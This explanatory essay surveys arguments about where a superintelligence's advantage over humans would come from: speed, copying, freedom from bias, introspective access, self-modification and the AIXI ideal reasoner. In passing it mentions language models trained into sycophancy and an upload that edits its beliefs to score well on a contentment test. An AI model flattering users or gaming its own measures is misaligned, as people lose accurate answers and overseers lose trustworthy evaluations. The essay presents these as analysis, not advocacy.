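# Sources of a superintelligent system's advantage over humans: reasoning quality, bias reduction and self-modification

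## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have given many reasons why a machine might reach that level. Some are simple. Computers are fast and have large memories, and anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of one program. Other reasons concern how the machine thinks. It might reason with fewer systematic errors than people do, or be able to inspect its own processes or change itself. If a machine did outperform people at nearly everything, which of these properties would explain it?

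### Superintelligence and its forms

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy's *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). Breadth is essential to the definition. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls software that beats people in only one or a few domains a "savant", such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold.

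*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, gives a later and stricter definition. It defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. The researchers regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

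The advantage a system needs depends on whether it is compared with one person or an organization. Ten thousand copies of a program with ordinary expert ability would beat one expert at any job that divides into parts. The same copies would start roughly level with an organization of ten thousand experts, and would need greater speed, smoother coordination or better thinking to beat it.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares these to the ways a baker could be better, by baking a cake faster,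 baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

The definition of the quality form is nearly circular. Being "smarter" might consist of making fewer systematic errors, having access to one's own workings or being able to change oneself, and all three belong under quality. The term "reasoning quality" makes the comparison more precise. It means how accurate a system's conclusions and choices are, given the same information and the same amount of computation. A machine that does better only because it has read more or calculated for longer does not have better reasoning quality in this sense.

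Speed, memory, copying and the sharing of experience are scale advantages, which grow with computing power and do not require better reasoning. Genewein and colleagues list six such advantages, including input and output speed, working memory and lossless replication. Bostrom's list of ten advantages, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, includes both scale advantages and others, such as the ease of editing software.

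Quality and scale partly overlap. A system could modify its own code to run faster, and a fast system could use its extra time to find better ways to reason. Bostrom allows for this by distinguishing direct reach, meaning the tasks that suit each form of superintelligence, from indirect reach, which may be the same for all three forms because each could eventually produce the others.

### Bias, noise and missing information

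People make mistakes for at least three reasons: bias, noise and missing information. A machine might avoid some of these without avoiding the rest. Suppose the drive to the airport usually takes forty minutes. A colleague who always says thirty is biased. A colleague who says thirty one day and fifty another for the same drive is noisy. A colleague who is neither biased nor noisy will still be wrong on the day an accident closes the road if they haven't heard about it.

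A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment that runs in a predictable direction. In a famous laboratory case, the "Linda problem", people read about a woman named Linda and judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is an error because a combination of two things can never be more probable than either one alone.

Noise is unsystematic scatter in judgments of the same case, so it can be detected only by comparing several judgments of that case. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist and Nesterak discussed an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters' judgments of the same case to differ by about 10 percent. The actual figure was closer to 55 percent.

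A short formula relates the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average judgment minus the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the judgments from their own average, so it measures noise. Suppose three people guess 25, 30 and 35 minutes for the forty-minute drive. Their average is 30, so the bias is −10 and its square is 100. The guesses are 5, 0 and 5 minutes from their average, so the variance is about 16.7. The squared bias plus the variance is about 116.7, which equals the average of the squared errors (the errors are 15, 10 and 5 minutes).

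Missing information enters when the thing to predict is itself uncertain. The formula then gains a further term, a floor that no judge can get below without learning more. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate the separation with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice while forecasters state the probability of two heads. Scoring their forecasters by squared error, with 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else, gives these results:

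| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Knows neither toss; no bias, no noise | always 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Knows neither toss; thinks heads has probability 0.6 | always 0.36 | 0.1996 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0 or 0.5 | 0.2500 |
| Knows the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.1250 |

The bias adds 0.0121, the square of the gap between 0.36 and 0.25. The noise adds 0.0625, the variance of the forecasts. Knowing the first toss lowers the floor by 0.0625. Variation in judgments is therefore not a fault in itself, since the last two forecasters' answers have the same spread but only one set is correlated with the outcome.

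Noise, bias and lack of information also have different remedies. Averaging many independent judgments reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias they share. Copying a machine and averaging the copies' judgments can therefore make it more accurate even if no single copy reasons better, though copies of one program will tend to share its biases. Information comes from reading, sensors and memory, which mostly depend on scale.

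### Models, reasoning models and agents

Most of the current evidence about machines concerns large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a large number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, the network predicts the next fragment of text throughout an enormous body of writing, and a learning procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The model answers a question by producing one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice, so the same question can get different answers. A reasoning model has been trained further, with rewards for good results, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed during an experiment.

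An agent is a model that can act. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, represent an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that supplies instructions, memory and tools and controls the order of steps. The agent's behavior depends on both, so two agents with the same model can differ a good deal in ability.

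The error formula also applies to these systems, if used with care. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask one model the same question many times. They count error as bias when the model repeats the same wrong answer and as variance when its answers scatter, and they call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". The split depends on how one defines the model's average answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that under their main measure, when each run yields one definite answer, the bias term is zero on any question where the most common answer is correct. If a model is right six times in ten and gives one particular wrong answer the other four times, its error would count as almost entirely variance, though many readers would see those four answers as a systematic error.

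### Introspective access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access, the philosophers' term for a person's special knowledge of their own mind. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a medical measurement. Introspective access is the corresponding ability in a system to give reports of its internal states that are caused by those states rather than guessed from its outward behavior.

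Researchers disagree about what a model's self-report must satisfy to count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only that the report be accurate and that a causal process link the internal state to the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) also requires that the model report on its own state better than another model could from the same outside information.

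The two standards give different results for sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can write a sentence and then correctly judge whether its temperature was high or low. The judgment follows the sentence's style, which any reader can see, rather than the setting itself. So temperature affects the judgment through style, but the model has no advantage over an outsider in making it.

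*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's description of its own internal state to count as introspective awareness. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training included that phrase fails this second condition. Third, the state must influence the description internally, not through the model's earlier output. Fourth, the model must have represented the fact about its state before putting it into words. Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, has only indirect evidence on this last condition.

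An agent with the right permissions can read its own source code, instructions and logs, which may be very useful for finding faults. This is not introspective access, because an engineer with the same files could learn the same things. Human introspection may be limited too, since some accounts give people much less privileged access to their own minds than they suppose.

### What a system might change

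Self-modification means that a system makes lasting changes to its own code, parameters or procedures. Ren and colleagues count only durable changes as self-improvement. They exclude the change in behavior when a model picks up a pattern from examples in a conversation, because it lasts only until the conversation ends.

The scaffold is the easiest part for an agent to change. The agent can edit its instructions, reorganize its memory, write a new tool or alter the rules for using one, all without changing the model. These changes are quick to make and easy to undo. Changing the model's learned parameters takes more time and computation. A learning procedure updates the model using the agent's attempts, scores or critiques as training data. The resulting changes are more stable and affect the model's behavior generally.

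A system might also change the process that trains its successors, which would improve them but leave the system itself unchanged. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide this work into systems engineering (making training run faster), data, and the design of the training algorithm. They expect most compounding gains to come from the algorithm, because hardware limits how fast code can run and human text is finite, whereas a better algorithm carries over to every later training run. This is a reason to look for compounding there, but it doesn't show how many better algorithms remain to be found or how hard they are to find.

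Recursive self-improvement is narrower than self-modification because each improvement must make the system better at producing the next. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives a contrasting case, a fixed training loop that keeps updating a robot's behavior without changing how it makes the updates. The field uses the term loosely. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) applies it to the repeated improvement of a model, a scaffold or the improvement procedure, while Chi and colleagues tie it to the process that produces AI systems. An announcement of recursive self-improvement may therefore describe anything from an agent that revises its own prompts to one that redesigns how its successors learn.

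### What "accounts for" means

A property's share of a machine's advantage over humans is the fraction of that advantage that would disappear if the machine lost the property and nothing else changed. If S is the machine's performance, H is the human level and S′ is the machine's performance without the property, the share is (S − S′) / (S − H). For example, if people score 50 on a broad test, the machine scores 90, and the same machine with human-like biases scores 80, then low bias accounts for a quarter of the lead.

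Trazzi and Yampolskiy in effect propose this operation as a safety measure. They would limit an AI's memory and processing, forbid it to rewrite its code, and build in human biases such as the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. They also treat speed and quality as separable, observing that a machine held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality.

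The shares need not add up to one. Suppose the machine that scores 90 falls to 70 without its low bias and to 60 without its speed. Low bias then accounts for half of the 40-point lead and speed for three quarters, because each adds more when the other is present. The shares can also add up to less than one. If either property alone would produce the whole lead, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear to contribute nothing.

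The share of the advantage measured for self-modification depends on when the ability is removed. If a finished system loses it, all its earlier gains remain, so the measured share may be close to zero. A system denied the ability from the start also lacks everything it would have built with it, so this is the relevant comparison for explaining how the system got ahead.

Nobody can yet run the test on a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from conceptual argument, mathematical theory, studies of human judgment, controlled experiments on AI models and the record of systems in use.

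## The proposed lists of advantages and the arguments behind them

Most conceptual arguments about machine advantages are lists of ways a digital mind would differ from a brain, with an explanation of why each difference would help. Four such lists appeared between 2012 and 2026. All four include speed and copying, but only one has a heading for freedom from bias, and none has one for introspective access.

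### Four lists compared

The oldest and broadest list is in Sotala (2012), *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, which considers any mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI built from scratch or an upload (a hypothetical human mind copied into software). Its four categories are hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. Hardware means processing power and memory. Self-improvement includes better algorithms, new mental modules (parts of a mind that specialize in one kind of information) and a motivational system free of boredom and fatigue. Co-operation includes copying, the absence of conflicting interests, clearer communication and the direct transfer of skills. The human handicaps are biases and computational limits that a machine might not share.

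Of Bostrom's ten advantages, which AI Impacts reprints, five concern hardware and five concern software. Some of the hardware gaps are very large. For example, nerve signals travel at 120 meters per second or less, while optical signals between processors travel at about 300 million meters per second. If any two parts of a system must exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, a biological brain has to fit into about a tenth of a cubic meter, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet.

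Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a shorter list in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They hold that physics permits minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep or eat, copy themselves and trade experiences. They mention higher-quality thinking separately, as a further advantage.

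Genewein and colleagues list six advantages, all of which grow with computing power. Besides those already mentioned, the six include faster internal processing, the ability to move between computers, and the sharing of experience among copies. Identical copies could also pool the parameter updates each makes while learning.

| | Sotala | Bostrom, in AI Impacts | If Anyone Builds It | Genewein and colleagues |
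|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, memory and size | Serial and parallel processing power; memory | Speed of components; speed of internal signals; number of components; storage; reliability, lifespan and sensors | Speed of thought; no sleep or food | Input and output speed; processing speed; working memory |
| Copying and sharing | Copying; perfect co-operation; communication; transfer of skills | Copying; shared goals; shared memories | Copying; trading experiences | Lossless copying; sharing of experience; moving between computers |
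| Self-modification | Better algorithms; new modules; changeable motivation | Nearest items: ease of editing; new modules and algorithms | Not listed | A route to superintelligence, not a listed advantage |
| Freedom from bias | A category of its own | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Introspective access | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The advantage on Bostrom's list closest to freedom from bias is reliability. Transistors fail less often than neurons, so a digital mind could use fewer components to guard against errors. But this concerns hardware faults, and a perfectly reliable chip will still run a biased program as written. The ability to add new mental modules, also on Bostrom's list, is a closer match for better reasoning. People see effortlessly because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision, and a machine with similar machinery for engineering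 or business strategy would have a large advantage over people, who must think such things through slowly.

In the Genewein list, the researchers set out to include only properties that grow with computing power, so the omission of bias is not evidence that it is unimportant. Elsewhere they point out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, however much computing power one adds. The breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions and rules of thumb, which suggests that quality matters a good deal.

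Still, one can argue for a large machine advantage without mentioning bias. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) on Sotala's paper sets the bias category aside and finds that the other three make a "reasonably powerful case" for a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and suggest that strong superiority on one or two dimensions might be enough. They point to the Spanish conquistadors, who overcame other peoples even though their brains were no different. The example shows that a modest lead in technology and planning can bring dominance, but it doesn't show which cognitive property would give a machine such a lead.

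### The arithmetic of speed

Speed is the easiest advantage to put into numbers. Bostrom compares a neuron's peak rate of about 200 signals per second (200 hertz) with a microprocessor's 2 billion steps per second (2 gigahertz):

2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

A processor step accomplishes much less than a neural signal, so this overstates the advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It, allow for the difference by supposing that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike:

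10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

At that rate a machine would get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

They assume the figure of 1,000 and regard it as generous. It counts sequential steps, and any number of transistors may work in parallel at each step. It is not an estimate of what a faithful simulation of a neuron would take, and it leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on that computation, but they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand sequential steps.

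So the result is a claim about what transistors could do in principle, and an actual machine could be much slower. It assumes a program that thinks as well as a person in a comparable number of steps. Real computers also spend much of their time moving data between memory and processor, which the clock rate does not measure.

Speed also requires computing power. According to the essay *Human level is not the limit*, a computer could do a computation in a millionth of the time if it applied a million times the computing power per second. Sotala collected estimates of the computing power needed to run a mind, which range from 10¹¹ operations per second for an efficient AI to 10²⁵ for a detailed upload running in real time. If the right figure is 10¹⁴, a mind running 10,000 times faster needs 10¹⁸. The same hardware could instead run 10,000 copies at human speed. Because extra speed and extra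 copies use the same hardware, adding up their benefits as if they were independent counts that hardware twice.

Faster thinking won't speed up some work. Genewein and colleagues point out that the physical world runs in real time, so experiments on organisms or economies can't be sped up unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. Speed alone also doesn't correct systematic errors. A fast mind with a biased method reaches the same wrong answer sooner, unless it uses the time it saves to check its work.

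### Copies and parallel work

Adding processors or copies helps only with work that divides into parts. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed up the whole task by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

The term 1 − *f* is the part that must run in sequence, and it stays the same size however many processors there are. The following values show how soon it takes over:

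| Share of the task that divides | 10 processors | 1,000 processors | 10,000 processors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 100 |

If 95 percent of a task can be split among processors, going from 1,000 processors to 10,000 barely speeds it up. The same limit applies to a fast thinker that has to wait for physical processes. If half the time on a biology project is spent waiting for cells to grow, thinking 10,000 times faster can at most halve the project's length.

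Sotala replies to this with an argument from Gustafson (1988). People with more processors usually take on larger problems, and the part that grows is mostly the part that can be divided among processors. Ten thousand processors may not finish today's task much sooner, but they can handle a far more detailed version of it in the same time. For a mind, the extra capacity might work like a larger working memory, letting it weigh more considerations in each decision.

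Readers in the LessWrong thread *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon intelligence explosion* raised another weakness of copies of one mind. One commenter imagined copies dividing up a literature search and then following the same references because they share the same interests. The copies might also all neglect the same promising idea, as a billion Einsteins might ignore quantum physics. This is the problem of shared bias again, applied to the choice of research topics. A population of copies needs some variety to get the full benefit of its size. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it assumes that the parts of the work don't overlap.

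### Three kinds of human bias

Sotala's fourth category contains the main argument that machines could have an advantage by lacking human biases. It groups biases by origin, and each origin suggests a different reason a machine might not have them.

Some biases come from limited computation or from assumptions that no longer hold. People asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, and use that answer as their forecast. They can consider why growth might slow, but only with deliberate effort. A machine might edit the shortcut or have enough computing power to do without it. As evidence that limited computation is partly to blame, Sotala cites a finding by Stanovich and West (1998) that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias. This is a correlation, so other factors, such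 as better education, could also explain it. If more computing power removes these biases, their absence is partly a scale advantage, and Sotala includes overcoming bias among the advantages that better hardware would strengthen.

Other biases come from using human minds as the model for all minds. People attribute human limits to God or to an AI even when experimenters tell them not to. When calm, they also overestimate how much self-control they will have when angry or aroused. Sotala traces this habit to evolution, since for most of human history the minds that mattered were human ones. An AI with a different origin would not have this habit, but it might also begin without a good model of people, so at first each side could misunderstand the other. The AI would gain an advantage later if it could change itself faster than people learned to predict it.

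Sotala's remaining kind of bias is socially motivated belief. Sotala proposes that people evolved to hold beliefs that bring social benefits, whether or not the beliefs are true. For example, someone who sincerely expects to succeed will find it easier to attract allies. People may also use reasoning mainly to justify their first emotional reaction. A machine that did not need allies would have no such reason to deceive itself, and Sotala thinks it could be "immensely more effective" at finding correct theories if this bias is strong in people. The claim depends heavily on that condition.

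### Self-access and the argument from moral failings

*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026), a later work of moral philosophy, asks what would follow if AI systems came to have ethical views of their own. Lu expects a superintelligence to surpass people morally because people have cognitive biases, limited rationality and little ability to examine their own thinking. The wording of a case sways their moral judgments. They can't work out what several ethical theories imply at once, and they often fail to do what they have decided is right. They reflect on their moral views only occasionally, often without access to the processes that produced them. A superintelligence could check its judgments against large amounts of data from moral psychology, derive all its decisions from one set of aims, and log every step of its moral reasoning for later audit.

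Part of this conclusion follows from Lu's definition of a superintelligence as a system that outperforms every human at the tasks people perform, since moral reasoning is one of those tasks. The human failings therefore explain a superiority that the definition already assumes. The proposed calibration also has a problem, because data from moral psychology record people's judgments, including their biases. A machine could compare answers to two wordings of the same case and detect that the wording had an effect, but the data alone would not show which answer was right.

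A commenter in the *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon intelligence explosion* thread proposed "self-transparency" as an advantage. An AI that discovered a mistake could search its memories to find where its reasoning failed, whereas people mostly remember their conclusions and forget the steps. The AI could also reconstruct any past state exactly if it stored occasional snapshots and replayed its inputs. It could then run slightly different versions of itself from the same starting point and compare the results, with a degree of control that experiments on people never achieve.

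An engineer with the same snapshots could run the same comparisons, so comparing snapshots of oneself, like reading one's own source code, isn't introspective access. The advantage comes from cheap storage and exact copying, which already appear on the lists as scale advantages. An argument for introspective access would have to show that a system gains something from reporting its states directly that it could not get by reading its own records.

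### From human handicap to machine advantage

Arguments from human failings follow a common pattern. People have a handicap that makes them perform worse, and a machine need not have it, so the machine will do better. The weak step is inferring that a machine does not have the handicap because it need not have it. Sotala avoids this inference, writing only that an AI *might* never have the biases.

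Training can reintroduce a human bias. Lu observes that current language models tend to please their users to the point of sycophancy, because developers train them on human preferences. A model that has learned to tell people what they like to hear has something close to socially motivated belief, though it has no evolutionary history and needs no allies. A machine can also make errors that no person makes. If human biases lower people's scores on some test by 10 points and the machine's errors lower its score by 15, then freedom from human bias has not put the machine ahead.

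Some human limitations may also be useful. Genewein and colleagues list fast input and output as an advantage, but they also report a contrary argument by Neil Lawrence. People take in and give out information more slowly than they can process it internally, and Lawrence argues that this forces them to form compact, abstract models of the world and of one another. A machine without this bottleneck might never need such abstractions and so might not develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether this is enough. Some psychologists similarly argue that biased rules of thumb can beat more elaborate methods when information is scarce.

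The inference is strongest for plain physical limits. Tiredness has no obvious benefit for someone trying to finish a calculation, and the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human head for reasons unrelated to thinking. Removing even these limits is not sufficient, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human's.

### Whether minds are easy to modify

According to Sotala, most of the advantages depend either on hardware continuing to improve or on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Six depend to some degree on the second condition: greater parallel power, freedom from bias, new mental modules, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills. Bias reduction and self-modification are therefore less separate than the categories suggest, since an AI that picked up biases in training has to modify itself to remove them unless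 its developers do so.

Minds may not be so easy to change. Loosemore (2007) argues that the behavior of a whole mind may not follow in any tractable way from the rules that govern its parts, in which case nobody could calculate what a given change would do. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) ask whether general intelligence has a compact theory, like relativity, or is a collection of special tricks, like a Swiss army knife. Improving a collection of tricks would be slow, because improving one would give little guidance for improving the next.

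A mind could, however, improve itself without understanding why the changes work. It could make thousands of copies of itself, change each one slightly, test them all and keep the best. Sotala describes this method and accepts that some changes might cause problems that appear only much later, so each copy would need long and intensive testing. Bostrom's "editability" also refers mainly to the ease of such experiments. Trial and error uses a lot of hardware, which makes self-modification depend on scale. It also needs a test that measures the right thing. For example, an upload distressed by its friends' deaths might edit itself to believe that they are still alive, and would then score very well on a test of contentment.

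The history of software gives some support to the optimists. On one production-planning problem, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. More recently, the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of performance has fallen roughly threefold each year, which Genewein and colleagues attribute mostly to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. Such progress does not seem to need a compact theory of intelligence. Better algorithms also count as better reasoning quality when they give more accurate answers for the same computation. But human researchers found most of these improvements by working on programs from the outside, so the figures indicate how much room there was for improvement, not how much of it a system could find by examining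 itself.

According to IEET, machines' advantages support the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, only if those advantages help with the design work. Better algorithms and new modules for programming would clearly help. None of the four lists settles whether the gains would then compound, which is a question for growth models of self-improvement.

### The comparison with organizations

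Bach (2010), whose objection Sotala discusses, argues that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, AI would give organizations more of the same kind of power they already have. The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* extends the comparison to self-improvement, and organizations do reorganize themselves, hire better people and buy faster computers.

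Sotala replies that organizations have only some of the advantages on the list. Hiring more people lets an organization do more work in parallel but does not make anyone think faster. Rules such as peer review can reduce bias, but working in a group introduces new biases, including groupthink. An organization can't design new mental modules for its members. It also becomes less efficient as it grows, and small groups inside it may use it for their own purposes.

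The reply is most convincing about serial speed and new modules, for which organizations have no real substitute, and less convincing about co-operation. Sotala claims that organizations have none of the co-operative advantages of digital minds, but training courses and manuals do transfer skills, though slowly and with losses. Machines might not co-operate perfectly either. IEET suggests that some self-interest might prove a "good trick" for any very intelligent machine, in which case its copies could come into conflict with each other. Organizations can also run AI systems, so a comparison between machines and organizations depends on which machines the organizations are allowed to use.

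Genewein and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by limiting the experts in their standard to 2010 technology. Low noise gives a machine less of an advantage over an organization than over one person, because an organization can average its members' judgments. Freedom from bias would matter mainly where people err in the same direction and their institutions fail to correct the error.

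## What theory says about bias and ideal reasoning

A branch of computer science called universal artificial intelligence sets an upper limit on how good a reasoner could be, which none of the lists of machine advantages does. It defines an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and compares other agents with it. Even this ideal reasoner can be biased. Research in statistics and psychology also shows that, under realistic conditions, a biased method is sometimes more accurate than an unbiased one.

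### AIXI, an ideal reasoner

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner. No one could run it as a program. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. The reward is a number that measures how well things are going. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. AIXI aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, but it doesn't know how its environment works.

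It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It takes as its hypotheses all the environments that a computer program could simulate.
2. It gives each hypothesis a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones.
3. After each observation it multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights. This is Bayes' rule.
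4. It works through all possible future actions and responses, averages the rewards over the hypotheses according to their weights, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

A coin game from Hutter and Shane Legg's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) can illustrate these steps. In each round someone tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar for guessing the number of heads. Suppose the only two hypotheses are that the coins are fair and that both always land heads. If the program for the rigged coins is three bits longer, the fair hypothesis starts with eight times the weight, or 8/9 against 1/9. Guessing one head has an expected reward of 44 cents and guessing two has 33 cents, so AIXI guesses one. If both coins then land heads in each of the first two rounds, the weight of the fair hypothesis falls to 1/3. The expected reward is now 75 cents for guessing two heads and 17 cents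 for guessing one, so AIXI switches to two.

The preference for simple hypotheses is a version of Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, following the rule 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but computing it takes a longer program.

### The Legg-Hutter measure and the room above people

Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence:

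Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers all computable environments. An agent therefore scores well by earning reward in many environments, and simpler environments count for more.

*Universal Intelligence* ranks several agents on this scale. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses every pattern. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations outranks Deep Blue. The program's score rises if it remembers two steps back instead of one, and again if it plans two steps ahead. AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest possible score.

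That score is an average, so AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if the player answers "yes". By the thirteenth round any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player that missed the pattern might say no and survive.

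Given one assumption, the theory does prove that there is room above human level. The assumption, which most researchers accept, is that a computer could in principle simulate any finite physical process, including a person. No computable agent can reach AIXI's score, which is the maximum, because AIXI's choices are not computable. Under the assumption, every person therefore scores below the maximum. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also proves that computable agents can come as close to the maximum as one likes, so for any given person, some computable agent would score higher.

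The proof doesn't show how large the gap is. Nobody knows the human score, and Legg and Hutter suspected that it might not be high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for processing the human senses. The near-ideal agent in the proof is a lookup table that stores AIXI's action for every possible history up to some length, after which the remaining rewards are too small to matter. With ten possible observations at each step, a table covering twenty steps needs more than 10²⁰ entries, and no general method exists for filling them in.

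Such a table would score almost as well as AIXI without any reasoning. The measure places no limit on memory or computation, whereas reasoning quality is a comparison between systems with the same amount of both. AIXI's lead over people therefore reflects both better reasoning and unlimited scale, and the score can't separate the two.

### Why the ideal is a poor guide to real systems

Some uncomputable quantities can be approached by a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such program can find the ideal agent AIXI's choices, partly because no program of this kind can always determine whether two actions are exactly equally good. Such a program can find the choices of an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, if the value of future rewards is also defined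 suitably. But nobody running the program would know when its current answer had become a good one.

Long-run guarantees have a similar weakness. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that an agent called AIQI approximates AIXI's defining kind of optimality as its experience grows without limit. Such a result doesn't establish how well a system will do after a given amount of time, which matters when it has a deadline. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) also acknowledge that a practical test of how close a system is to the ideal is not straightforward to build, because the score is computable only in the limit.

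Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for building a modern engine. Brute-force approximations of AIXI improve with more computing power, but even steady gains require very rapid growth in computation. A specialized program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the tests become broader. The researchers also see a resemblance between training a large model to predict enormous amounts of text and a limited version of AIXI's learning step. They consider this a reason to think that current methods could achieve a lot, but not a conclusive one.

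### How a bad assumption survives unlimited computation

AIXI's starting weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for pure prediction. When the ideal predictor forecasts a sequence that follows a fixed rule, changing the language changes its total number of mistakes by at most a constant, so enough data will correct a poor starting assumption.

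Once the agent can act, the choice of language can be disastrous. In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that favors the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows a certain rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. As long as the agent obeys, this hypothesis predicts the same observations as the normal ones, so no evidence can lower its weight.

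In one version of the construction, the dogmatic hypothesis starts with 100 times the weight of all the normal hypotheses together. Breaking the rule then has an expected value of at most 1/101, even if it would bring the maximum reward of 1 in a normal world. AIXI will follow the rule whenever it expects to earn more than that by doing so. If the rule is to predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the digits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. AIXI has unlimited computation and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but the bias remains because it lies in the starting weights.

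The remedy is exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. However, one agent with a proven guarantee of learning has to explore by taking actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but researchers have not agreed on how to identify a natural one. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to the preference for simplicity itself, because they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. If they are right, even the ordinary version of AIXI begins with an assumption that could be wrong.

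### Limits on any reasoner

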